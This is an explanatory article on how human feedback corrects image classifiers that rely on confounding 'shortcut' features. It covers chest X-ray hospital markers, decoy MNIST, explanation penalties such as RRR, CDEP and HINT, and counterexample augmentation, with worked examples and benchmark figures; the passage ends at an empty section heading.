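# Human feedback against confounding features: how it corrects trained models, what it changes inside them, and where it fails

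## What is a confounding feature, and what does feedback against it consist of?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. To build one, developers collect correctly labeled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs match the labels. The network may learn to depend on anything in the pictures that correlates with the label, including things that have nothing to do with the task. A feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a valid reason for it is a confounder, also called a "shortcut" or "spurious feature". A core feature is a valid reason for the label and still predicts it when the confounder changes. Human feedback against confounders is a family of methods in which someone who knows the task specifies which regions, words or internal features the model should ignore, and a training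 procedure uses this information to correct the model.

Whether a feature is a confounder depends on the task, and nobody can read it off the data alone. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes this precise. A task maps a set of input features to a target, and some of the inputs are relevant to solving it in the intended way. Any correlation between the target and an input outside the relevant set is spurious, however strong it is, and a model takes a shortcut when its decisions rest on such a correlation. The survey's running example is a classifier that has to sort photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label, but a landbird photographed at a lake is still a landbird. If the task were to name the habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird the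 confounder. That correlation exists in the world. Others come from the way someone collected the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. (In causal inference "confounder" has a narrower meaning, a common cause of two variables. Work on human feedback applies the word to the misleading feature itself.)

The phenomenon is often called Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. Careful examination showed that he was responding to slight changes in the questioner's face and could not answer without seeing it.

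Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested the networks on new X-rays from both systems and from a third in Indiana. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance. The network trained on both systems reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems but 0.815 on those from Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in X-rays from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%), so ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, reached 0.861. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct on more than 99.9% of X-rays from each system. Heat maps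 showed that it had detected a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame.

The gap between 0.931 and 0.815 could have other causes, since the Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia cases and its patients were different. The same team tested the confounder more directly by drawing cohorts of 20,000 patients in which the overall rate of pneumonia stayed at 5% and only its division between the two training hospitals changed. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Strengthening the confounder therefore lowered the Indiana score while raising the score on the training hospitals, which is the kind developers normally see.

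Chest X-rays can contain confounding features other than hospital markers. *RoentMod*, a recent paper, lists age, sex and body size, which networks can estimate from the image, and devices such as pacemakers and tubes.

### Why training settles on the easier cue

Training only optimizes a network to match the labels. The label "waterbird" doesn't indicate which part of a photograph makes it true, so a network that uses the water can satisfy the training objective as well as one that uses the bird. Which network emerges depends on the learning procedure. The standard one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), makes many small weight adjustments that each reduce the error on a handful of examples, and it tends to find simple functions.

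Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured the strength of this preference in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They call a feature simple if a decision boundary with few straight pieces can separate the classes using that feature alone. In one experiment, they placed a handwritten digit above a colour photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the label. They then shuffled one half at a time across the test images. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made no difference, so the networks were relying only on the digits. On synthetic data, the networks still favoured the simple feature when it allowed at most 95% accuracy and the complex features allowed 100%.

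In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) show how a network can learn a spurious feature instead of the real rule, using a model simple enough for proofs. The inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The label is y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 exactly when the first two entries differ, so neither entry predicts it alone. The third entry equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples. SGD learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast. The network then correctly classifies the majority of examples, those where the third entry agrees with the label, by a wide margin. Examples classified this confidently barely change the weights, so further training does little to teach the network the real rule. Accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority, with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the rule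 if the third entry were uninformative.

The proof requires a correlation so strong that the minority's share shrinks to zero as the inputs get longer. For a fixed λ, there is only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule but also retains the third entry, with the two features in separate subnetworks.

More data does not reliably stop a model from learning a confounding feature. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule's description and the length of the data's description once the rule is known. A learner switches from a simple cue to a complex one only when the better predictions shorten the description of the data by more than the complex rule adds. Additional data can therefore rule out a trivial shortcut, but it can also lead the learner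 to adopt a complicated cue that is just as unreliable. Ease of learning also doesn't fully explain why networks take shortcuts. The 2024 survey notes that they sometimes take one that is no easier to learn than the core feature, and that a clean confounder may predict the available data better than a noisy core feature.

A held-out test set does not expose any of this if it comes from the same source as the training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small fully connected network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the positions varied freely, so it had learned location. In the original data, the network could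 have separated stars from moons by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more data of the same kind cannot show which rule it learned, and nothing in the training data indicates that shape is the intended one. That information has to come from data in which the confounder varies or from a person.

Where suitable test data exist, testers often measure worst-group accuracy. They group the examples by combination of label and confounder (landbirds on land, landbirds on water, and so on), compute the accuracy within each group and report the lowest. If the confounder agrees with the label in 95% of the test images, a network that uses only the confounder has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

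### The running example: decoy Fashion-MNIST

Much of the research on human feedback uses artificial confounders because the experimenter then knows the right correction. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built the Decoy MNIST dataset by adding a 4×4 grey square to a randomly chosen corner of every image in a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training set, the shade of the square is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Every 0 therefore has a square of shade 255, and every 9 has a square of shade 30. In the test set, the shade is random.

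Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, applied the same construction to Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. Here too, the square's position is uninformative, and its shade indicates the class only during training. An uncorrected network's accuracy falls from 97.8% on the training images to 48.2% on the test images.

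The dataset is convenient because an experimenter can mark the square exactly, repaint it, and train the same network on clean pictures for comparison. It is also an easier case than the X-ray study. Zech and colleagues divided each X-ray into 49 subregions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. So a radiologist who blotted out the metal token would have removed very little of the confounding information.

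### The feedback loop

Explanatory interactive learning, or XIL, is a training loop in which a person sees the model's prediction and its explanation and can correct both. It began with Teso and Kersting's 2018 preprint, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, which became the 2019 paper. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes a forerunner called EluciDebug, an email sorter that displayed the words behind each decision and let users adjust their weights directly. That works for a simple statistical classifier whose parameters correspond to words. Users can't interpret the weights of a deep network, so their corrections have to change those weights through training.

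An explanation, or attribution, is a score for each part of the input that estimates how much that part contributed to the prediction. On the decoy data, one round of the loop runs like this:

1. The program selects an image, say an ankle boot, and the current network predicts "ankle boot".
2. An explanation method scores the parts of the image. Teso and Kersting used LIME, which alters the image in many ways, records how the prediction responds and fits a simple linear model to the results. The corner square gets a high score.
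3. The person checks the label and the explanation. The label is right, but the square is no reason for it, so the person marks the square as irrelevant.
4. The program converts the mark into a training signal and retrains the network, and the next round begins. The loop ends when the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

The loop extends active learning, in which the program picks the most informative unlabelled examples and asks a person to label them. Active learning can't correct the reasons behind a correct prediction, because the label only confirms the prediction. Teso and Kersting call this case "right for the wrong reasons" and ask the person to correct the explanation only when it occurs. When the prediction is wrong, they ask only for the label, because they assume the explanation must be wrong too. This assumption doesn't always hold for heat maps, since a network can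 depend on exactly the right part of a picture and still mistake a sandal for a sneaker.

In the experiments with corrections, a program stood in for the person, always marking every irrelevant part and never making a mistake. In a separate study of trust, 17 students watched a simulated learner but corrected nothing. Without explanations, 35% believed that it had learned the correct rule. With explanations, 65% believed this when the explanations settled on the correct rule and 12% when they did not, although the predictions were identical throughout. So explanations helped people notice a fault that the predictions did not reveal, at least on images of nine pixels. According to the preprint, explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training and may confuse the user, so it makes sense to show them only after some rounds.

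Later work often processes the feedback in batches. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) describes a debugging session, in which the user goes through images with the model's predictions and heat maps, followed by an update step that uses all the feedback.

### What a person can state

Feedback against a confounder comes in four main kinds, and they differ in what they are able to express.

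| Feedback | On the decoy data | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a region as irrelevant | "This corner square should not matter." | The confounder fills the image or overlaps the core feature |
| Marking a region as relevant | "The boot is what matters." | The network uses the right region but the wrong property of it |
| Rejecting a concept or internal feature | "The shade of added squares should not matter, wherever they are." | Someone must first locate the concept inside the network |
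| Judging an altered example | "With a darker square this is still a boot." | Someone must think of the alteration and be able to produce it |

A mask usually records the first two kinds. Ross and colleagues write it as a table A with one row per image and one column per pixel, where an entry of 1 means that the pixel should be irrelevant to that image's label. They decided against rewarding attention to relevant regions. An irrelevant pixel should have no influence on the classification, but nobody knows in advance how much influence a relevant pixel should have, and it should often have little when the network classifies the image easily.

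Region marks of either sort fail when the valid and invalid cues share a location. *Mask of Truth*, a study that blanked out parts of medical images, points to this risk in eye photographs, where a network for detecting glaucoma may rely on the correct region but use the wrong feature in it. Region marks also fail when the confounder has no specific location, such as a patient's age in a chest X-ray. Feedback about concepts suits both cases because it refers to a property without specifying its location.

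Teso and colleagues sort existing methods by what the person states and by how that feedback enters training. These are separate choices, so the same mark on the same square can become either an extra term in the training loss or a batch of new training images. Teso and Kersting used new images. For each marked part, their program makes several copies of the image, giving that part a random or substituted value and keeping the label the same. No person has to check these copies, called counterexamples, because the mark already implies their label.

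### Looking inside the network

Two explanation methods recur in this research. One is the input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. It is the derivative ∂ŷ/∂x_d of the predicted probability ŷ with respect to pixel d. One backward pass through the network computes it for all pixels, which is fast enough to do at every training step. The input gradient describes only very small changes. Ross and colleagues note that it can be uninformatively small for an image far from the decision boundary, where the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1.

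Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. The later layers of a convolutional network, the usual type for images, produce a stack of small grids, each showing where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the class score responds to it, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part as a heat map. It extends an earlier technique, class activation mapping (CAM), to a wider range of networks, and according to *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* it is now widely used to audit networks in medical imaging. The related maps in the pneumonia study had only 7×7 cells for an image of 224×224 pixels, so each cell covered a block 32 pixels wide.

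Both methods produce pictures of the input, whereas the representation is the list of numbers that the network's inner layers compute from each image, called activations. A researcher can test what a representation contains by training a linear probe on it, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the image, such as the shade of the corner square. Because a visible square will leave some trace in almost any network, the probe's result is hard to judge without a reference model, a network of the same kind whose training data lacked the confounding. For the decoy data, the reference model could be trained on pictures with no squares or on pictures with squares of random shade, but only in the second case can it learn from its training data that squares don't matter.

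### Three separate questions

After a correction, one can ask whether the explanation changed, whether the predictions changed, and whether the representation changed. The answers can differ.

Suppose that training has pushed the input gradient at the corner square to zero on every training image, so the heat maps look clean. The output could still depend on the shade, because the training images contain only ten shades, 25 levels apart, and the output could be flat at each of them and jump in between. Accuracy on the test images would then be as poor as before. Only a test in which the shade varies independently of the label can determine whether the predictions changed, so the answer depends on choosing the right test. In *Mask of Truth*, the AUC on masked images gave strong evidence of shortcut learning for chest X-rays and no sign of it for glaucoma, which is one reason the study also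 examined explanations and compared representations.

Good predictions leave the third question open. The last layer of a network may give no weight to the shade while the earlier layers still encode it as prominently as before, much like the leftover subnetwork in the analysis by LaBonte and Muthukumar. This may be harmless in a classifier that does one job and never changes, but it matters more when others build on the network. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical image representations, is motivated by the concern that a shortcut in a large pretrained model can spread to every task for which a hospital adapts the model.

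## How does penalising a model's explanations change its training?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that normally measures only how far the outputs are from the labels. An explanation penalty adds a term to the loss that grows when the explanation assigns importance to something a person has marked as irrelevant. On the decoy data, a network that uses the grey square then has a higher loss than one that uses the clothing, so training reduces the network's reliance on the square.

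Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), the method of Ross and colleagues, uses the input gradient as the explanation to penalise. Most later methods keep RRR's structure but use a different explanation.

### The RRR loss

For images n, classes k and pixels d, the loss is

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual label loss. Since yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the term adds up the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives each correct label. A correct label given probability 0.9 adds 0.11, and one given 0.1 adds 2.30.

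The middle term is the explanation penalty. For each image, it adds the logarithms of all the class probabilities and measures how quickly this sum changes as a pixel gets brighter. The mask A limits the penalty to pixels marked as irrelevant. Squaring the rate of change penalises increases and decreases equally. An image without marks adds nothing to the penalty, so people can annotate only some of the images.

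The last term is weight decay, a standard addition that pulls every weight θ towards zero. The developer chooses the coefficients λ₁ and λ₂. Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1000 and λ₂ to 0.0001 in most of their experiments.

The penalty uses log probabilities because they performed best in practice. It sums over all classes because this gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone. A linear model with two classes shows what these choices do.

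### A linear example

Suppose that a classifier has two inputs, a core feature with weight v and a confounder with weight w. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for one class and 1 − p for the other. As the confounder's value rises, log p changes at the rate (1 − p)w and log(1 − p) changes at the rate −pw. Their sum changes at the rate (1 − 2p)w. If only the confounder is marked, the penalty for this example is

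λ₁(1 − 2p)²w²

With w = 2 and p = 0.9, the rate is −1.6 and the penalty is 2.56λ₁. Ordinary weight decay on the same weight would be λ₂w², so the explanation penalty is a form of weight decay that applies only to the marked feature. Its strength depends on the prediction's confidence through the factor (1 − 2p)², which is 0.96 at p = 0.99, 0.64 at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 0.5. By contrast, the gradient of the probability itself, p(1 − p)w, shrinks as the classifier grows confident, from 0.18 at p = 0.9 to 0.02 at p = 0.99, so a penalty on that gradient would almost disappear on the confident predictions that a clean confounder produces.

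The penalty is zero at p = 0.5 however large w is, so the classifier can reduce it either by putting less weight on the confounder or by making less confident predictions.

If both inputs are +1 for one class and −1 for the other throughout the training data, the label loss depends only on v + w, so it does not favour either feature. An uncorrected classifier might reach w = 2 and v = 0.2, which gives p ≈ 0.9 for the correct class. Flipping the confounder's sign would then change the score to 0.2 − 2 = −1.8 and make the prediction wrong.

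Switching on the penalty at this point changes the forces on the two weights. The label loss pushes each of them up with a slope of 0.1. The penalty pushes w down with a slope of 3.71λ₁. It also pushes v down, with a slope of 1.15λ₁, because a larger core weight makes the prediction more confident and so raises the penalty on w. The result depends on the coefficient:

- If λ₁ is below about 0.027, the label loss wins and the confounder's weight keeps growing.
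- Between about 0.027 and 0.087, w falls and v rises, so weight moves directly from the confounder to the core feature.
- Above about 0.087, both weights fall at first, and the classifier becomes less certain before it can improve.

With λ₁ = 0.05, the two forces on w balance near w = 0.1 when p reaches 0.99, and v is then about 4.5. Flipping the confounder now leaves a score of 4.4, so the prediction is still correct. The weight on the confounder keeps shrinking because the label loss pushes less and less once the core feature accounts for the labels.

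This transfer requires a core feature that can predict the labels without the confounder. If the core feature is noisy, some training examples will remain whose labels only the confounder predicts, and on those the label loss keeps pushing w up.

### Choosing the coefficient

In the linear model, a large penalty coefficient lowers the core weight v only temporarily. The downward push on v is proportional to w², so it fades once the confounder's weight w is small, and v can then recover. In deep networks, however, Ross and colleagues found that when λ₁ was too large, the label loss became negligible next to the penalty and the network did no better than random guessing. A network that gives every class the same probability incurs no penalty, just like the linear classifier at p = 0.5, and this may be the easiest solution for training to reach.

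Developers usually choose such coefficients by accuracy on held-out data, which doesn't work here if those data contain the same confounder. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the label loss and the penalty are roughly equal. In their test, setting λ₁ ten times too high or too low made little difference to accuracy.

On Decoy MNIST, a network with two small hidden layers classified 55% of the test digits correctly when trained without masks. When trained with masks marking the squares, it matched the 96% that the same network reaches on ordinary digits.

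A second experiment used tiny colour images in which two rules separated the classes perfectly. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours, while in the other class neither was true. Without the penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. Masks marking the corners as irrelevant made it switch to the top-row rule, but over a wide range of penalty strengths and numbers of masks it used a mixture of both. A penalty that is too weak can therefore leave a network partly dependent on the confounder. The network needed masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to switch, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some images with masks.

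The same loss can also train networks without human marks. After each training run, a program marks the pixels with the largest gradients and trains a new network to avoid them. One repetition was enough to restore baseline accuracy on Decoy MNIST, though by the last repetition some networks were using the squares again. Someone who knows the task still has to choose among the resulting networks.

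### Replacing the explanation

The penalty works with any differentiable explanation. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes the main variants side by side and then tests them.

RRR-G, by Schramowski and colleagues (2020), penalises the Grad-CAM heat map inside the mask. This takes less computation than correcting a gradient at every pixel, but it is less precise. In the small network that Friedrich and colleagues used, assuming the usual 2×2 pooling, each cell of the map depends on a 14×14 block of pixels, so a cell next to a marked corner can still respond to part of the square.

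RBR (Right for Better Reasons; Shao and colleagues, 2021) uses influence functions. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) adapted these from statistics to estimate how a model's weights would change if one training example counted slightly more. The full calculation requires second derivatives that take a lot of computation. RBR uses a simplified version that measures how changing a pixel would alter the weight adjustments the image causes. It multiplies this measure by the input gradient, so the penalty on a marked pixel is large when the pixel affects both the output and what the network learns from the image.

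Contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP) tracks the contribution of a marked group of pixels through the network. At each layer, it splits the activations into a part β that comes from the marked group and a part γ that contains everything else. At the output, β and γ add up to the network's score. CDEP converts β to a probability scale and penalises the absolute difference between the result and a target set by the person. In the linear example, β is w times the confounder's value, which is 2 however confident the classifier is. CDEP thus measures the size of a contribution, whereas RRR measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the input.

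Rieger, Singh and colleagues designed CDEP partly to save computation (*Interpretations are Useful*, 2019). RRR must differentiate a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed for a batch. CDEP instead computes its scores during the ordinary forward pass. A developer can also freeze the early layers of a pretrained network and correct only the last ones, which takes little computation.

They tested it on photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). About half of the benign images contain a colourful patch and none of the malignant ones do, so a patch is a reliable sign of a benign lesion in these data. A program made the masks by dividing each image into segments and marking those whose colour differed strongly from light skin. The table gives the AUC and the F1 score for test images without patches. The F1 score combines the share of cancers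 found with the share of cancer predictions that are right.

| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Images with patches left out | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 |

CDEP did best, but its AUC was only 0.01 higher than that of simply leaving the images with patches out of training, which needs no penalty. The uncorrected network scored almost as well, so there was little for any correction to recover. The poor result for RRR is weak evidence against gradient penalties in general, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train it with small batches and a low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings.

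Because CDEP scores groups of features, it can use feedback that is not about a particular image region. In one test, each digit class had its own colour during training, and the colours were inverted at test time. Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0% with CDEP but stayed at 0.2% with RRR. The CDEP model still misclassified most test digits, and later methods address such confounders by penalising directions in the network's activations.

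### Rewarding the right region

Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT) instead uses marks on what should matter. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Taking a HINT* for visual question answering, in which a network receives a picture and a question about it. Such networks often answer from the question alone, for example answering "yellow" when asked the colour of bananas, even when the picture shows green ones.

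The human marks came from an experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer a question about it. The marks covered about 6% of the data. HINT divides the picture into regions and ranks them twice, by the human marks and by the gradient of the correct answer's score. For each pair of regions that the two rankings order differently, it adds the difference between their gradient scores to the loss. With ranking, nobody has to specify how large a relevant gradient should be, which is the problem that had led Ross and colleagues to penalise only irrelevant pixels.

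Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. Accuracy rose by 7 percentage points to 46.7%. They also applied the same ranking to the network's attention weights, which determine how much of each region enters the later layers. This was ineffective against the language bias because those layers could still produce answers without using the information from the regions.

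A model can improve after human feedback for reasons unrelated to the content of the feedback. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the HINT experiment with the wrong marks. Their uncorrected network scored 40.1% on the VQA-CP test set. Training with the human marks raised the score to 48.2%, while inverted marks, which rewarded the irrelevant regions, raised it to 48.0% and random marks raised it to 48.1%. The differences among the corrected networks were not statistically significant.

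They argue that the extra loss term disturbs training enough to weaken the learned link between question types and common answers. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with the human marks. As a further check, they dropped the marks and added a term that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applied to a fixed 1% of the data, this reached 48.9%. The human marks did slightly change the gradient-based explanations. With them, the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for 30% of the correct answers, more than with irrelevant or random marks. But the improvement in accuracy did not depend on the human marks.

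This result comes from one task and one type of confounder, a habit of language rather than a visible object. Even so, it means every method of this kind needs a control with meaningless marks.

### Six methods on the same data

Friedrich and colleagues included such a control when they compared RRR, RRR-G, RBR, CDEP, HINT and Teso and Kersting's counterexamples. For the decoy datasets, they trained a small convolutional network for 50 epochs (passes through the data) and repeated each run five times. A program supplied a correct mask for every training image. They then tried two kinds of poor feedback. Arbitrary masks covered a small rectangle at the top or bottom of the image, away from the square and the digit, and should have had no effect. Incomplete masks covered only half of the correct area.

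The first two columns of numbers below give test accuracy in per cent with correct masks. The next two give the change in percentage points from the uncorrected network on decoy Fashion-MNIST, and the last gives the training time on the same data.

| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Arbitrary masks | Incomplete masks | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | – | – | 95 |
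| RRR | 98.8 | 89.4 | +1.4 | +24.2 | 489 |
| RRR-G | 97.4 | 78.6 | +7.9 | +12.4 | 284 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 87.6 | −37.3 | +16.0 | 1,205 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | +12.2 | +16.8 | 445 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | −3.2 | +21.0 | 341 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | −1.2 | +3.4 | 179 |
| Trained without squares | 98.8 | 89.1 | – | – | – |

All six methods worked on the digits. On the clothing, RRR matched the network trained without squares, and RBR and counterexamples came close. Friedrich and colleagues also count RRR-G and CDEP as successes, but both remained more than ten points below that network. The figures also favour the penalties, because the team chose each coefficient by accuracy on the unconfounded test set. A developer with such a test set would know much more about the confounder than developers usually do.

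With correct masks, HINT did not improve on the uncorrected network, yet it gained 21 points with masks that covered only half of each item. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding the right region is not enough to overcome the confounder. But their version of HINT replaces the original's ranking loss with the squared difference between the Grad-CAM map and the mask. This penalises anything short of full activation on every marked pixel and any activation elsewhere, including in the corner. That change may have caused the failure, so we can conclude little from this result about the ranking loss.

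The most worrying result is that CDEP improved almost as much with arbitrary masks as with correct ones, gaining 17.8 and 18.2 points on the digits. Shrestha and colleagues found the same pattern for HINT. CDEP's improvement there did not require masks that showed where the square was. RRR gained 3.3 points with arbitrary masks and 19.9 with correct ones, so its improvement depended on the content of the feedback. RBR collapsed in some runs when the masks were wrong.

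Incomplete masks were often good enough. With them, RRR kept most of its gain on the clothing images, but counterexamples lost nearly all of theirs because the altered images still contained half of the square. When Friedrich and colleagues supplied masks for only some images, RRR overcame the confounder with a few dozen masks, while counterexamples needed considerably more.

Developers often discover a confounder after training, so in another experiment Friedrich and colleagues trained a network for 50 epochs without correction before switching the feedback on. All methods except CDEP and RBR recovered. With RRR, the penalty jumped and accuracy dropped sharply before rising again. The linear example would behave the same way with a large coefficient. A confounded classifier is confident and has a large w, so the penalty starts high and pushes both weights down. The team attributes the dip,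 and the failure of RBR, to coefficients that needed more tuning. RRR was the most stable method across coefficients from 0.01 to 1,000,000. RBR, HINT and CDEP sometimes dropped to random guessing during training.

They also measured how much of the confounder's area was active in the explanations after correction. On decoy Fashion-MNIST, RRR lowered this share from 25% to zero when measured with input gradients, the explanation it penalises. The share fell only from 35% to 24% when measured with Grad-CAM, and from 58% to 27% with LIME. There is no such measurement for the network trained without squares, so it's unclear how much of the remaining activity comes from the network and how much from the explanation methods.

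On the ISIC photographs, RRR-G reduced the active share of the patches in Grad-CAM maps from 35% to 1%, but accuracy on images without patches stayed at 88.4%. No other method raised it either. After correction with RRR, the heat maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a confounder that nobody had marked. A penalty discourages a model from using one feature but does not specify a replacement, so the model may switch to the next most convenient feature, which may be just as invalid.

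### Feedback as a restriction on the set of models

Penalties also affect how much labelled data training needs. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, treat an explanation as a condition that a model should meet. Start with H, the set of all models that a training procedure could produce. Feedback restricts it to H_τ, the models whose explanations violate the condition by at most τ on average. Ignoring a correction for the limited number of annotated images, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the trained model h satisfies

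err(h) ≤ err(h*_τ) + 2Rₙ(H_τ) + 2√(ln(4/δ)/2n)

Here err is the error rate on new data, h*_τ is the best model in the restricted set and n is the number of labelled examples. Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models in the set can fit random labels on n examples. If they can fit random labels well, a good fit to real labels is only weak evidence that a model will do well on new data. Restricting the set lowers Rₙ, but it can raise err(h*_τ) if the feedback excludes the best models.

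If the feedback specifies the direction of a linear model's gradient to within an angle τ, and there are many inputs, the complexity is multiplied by about τ. An angle of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, reduces it to a tenth. Achieving the same reduction without the feedback would take about a hundred times as many labels, because complexity falls with the square root of the number of labels. The calculation assumes inputs spread evenly over a sphere. For networks with one hidden layer, the bound improves only if τ is below 2B/3m, where m is the number of hidden units and B limits their total output weight.

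In Ross and colleagues' experiments on their colour images, when they marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 when nothing was marked. The benefit depended on which rule remained. Marking only the corners as irrelevant left the harder top-row rule and reduced accuracy until the dataset was large enough.

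A mask on the corner squares gives much less information than a gradient direction. A linear classifier for the decoy images would lose only 64 of its 784 weights, 16 for each corner. Most of the set H would remain, so the mask should only slightly reduce the number of labels needed.

People annotate only some images, so the model also has to meet the condition on the others. The correction left out of the formula above accounts for this. It shrinks as more images are annotated, and it is smaller for simple conditions. "Ignore the corner square" is a simple condition, which fits the finding that a few dozen masks were enough for RRR. Pukdee and colleagues tested a harder condition. They trained networks with one hidden layer to imitate a target network and gave them its exact gradients at 20 points. A penalty of the RRR type did not reliably make their gradients match the target's at new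 points. Alternating two steps worked better. One step finds a teacher model that meets the condition and stays close to the current model on unlabelled data, and the other trains a new model on the labels and the teacher's predictions. This method's advantage in accuracy was largest when labels were scarce.

The theorem does not explain why a penalty helps against a confounder, because it concerns error on data from the same source as the training data, where the grey square predicts the label perfectly. On such data, excluding models that use the square can't lower the best achievable error and may raise it, and any benefit from the penalty fades as the number of labels grows. The benefit against a confounder appears only on images where the shade of the square is random.

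## How can feedback be turned into new training examples?

The same human mark used in an explanation penalty can instead be used to change the training data. The penalty works only if the training procedure can compute gradients through the explanation, and someone has to choose the penalty's coefficient.

### Copies with the marked part replaced

Teso and Kersting's version, CAIPI, gets its explanations from LIME. It makes counterexamples, which are copies of a training example with the marked part changed and the label kept the same. The developer chooses how many copies to make for each marked part. CAIPI replaces that part with random values, an alternative value, or the same part of another training example from the same class. It then adds the copies to the training set and retrains the model.

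On the decoy data, the program has to randomise the shade of the square. Copying the square from another picture of the same class would not help, because every ankle boot picture has a square of shade 30.

Before the correction, a rule that uses only the shade classifies every training image correctly. With one randomised copy of each image added, the rule is still right on all the originals but on about a tenth of the copies, or 55% overall. With five copies per image, it is right on 25% overall. The clothing predicts the label in every image, so a network that uses the clothing can now reach a lower label loss than one that uses only the shade. The shade always remains somewhat informative, because the originals stay in the training set.

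A max-margin classifier gives a simple example of the effect. Training this type of linear model means finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label. If a core feature with weight v and a confounder with weight w are both +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the condition is v + w ≥ 1, and the weights with the smallest v² + w² are v = w = 0.5. A counterexample with the confounder flipped adds the condition v − w ≥ 1. The smallest weights that meet both conditions are v = 1 and w = 0, so the classifier no longer uses the confounder, and no one has to set a penalty coefficient.

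On decoy Fashion-MNIST, adding one counterexample per training image doubled the training set and raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%. With more counterexamples, accuracy passed the 85% that the input-gradient penalty (RRR) reached on the same network. Teso and Kersting corrected every training image in advance rather than interactively, using exact marks from a program. In a later comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, RRR slightly outperformed counterexamples, so the two methods probably perform about equally well when the marks are complete.

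The model must also be able to stop relying on the marked feature. Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI on the small colour images in which either the corners or the top row reveals the class. The counterexamples hardly changed a linear classifier that tends to spread its weight over many inputs, but they clearly moved one that pushes most weights to exactly zero towards whichever rule the corrections favoured.

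### Removing and inserting objects

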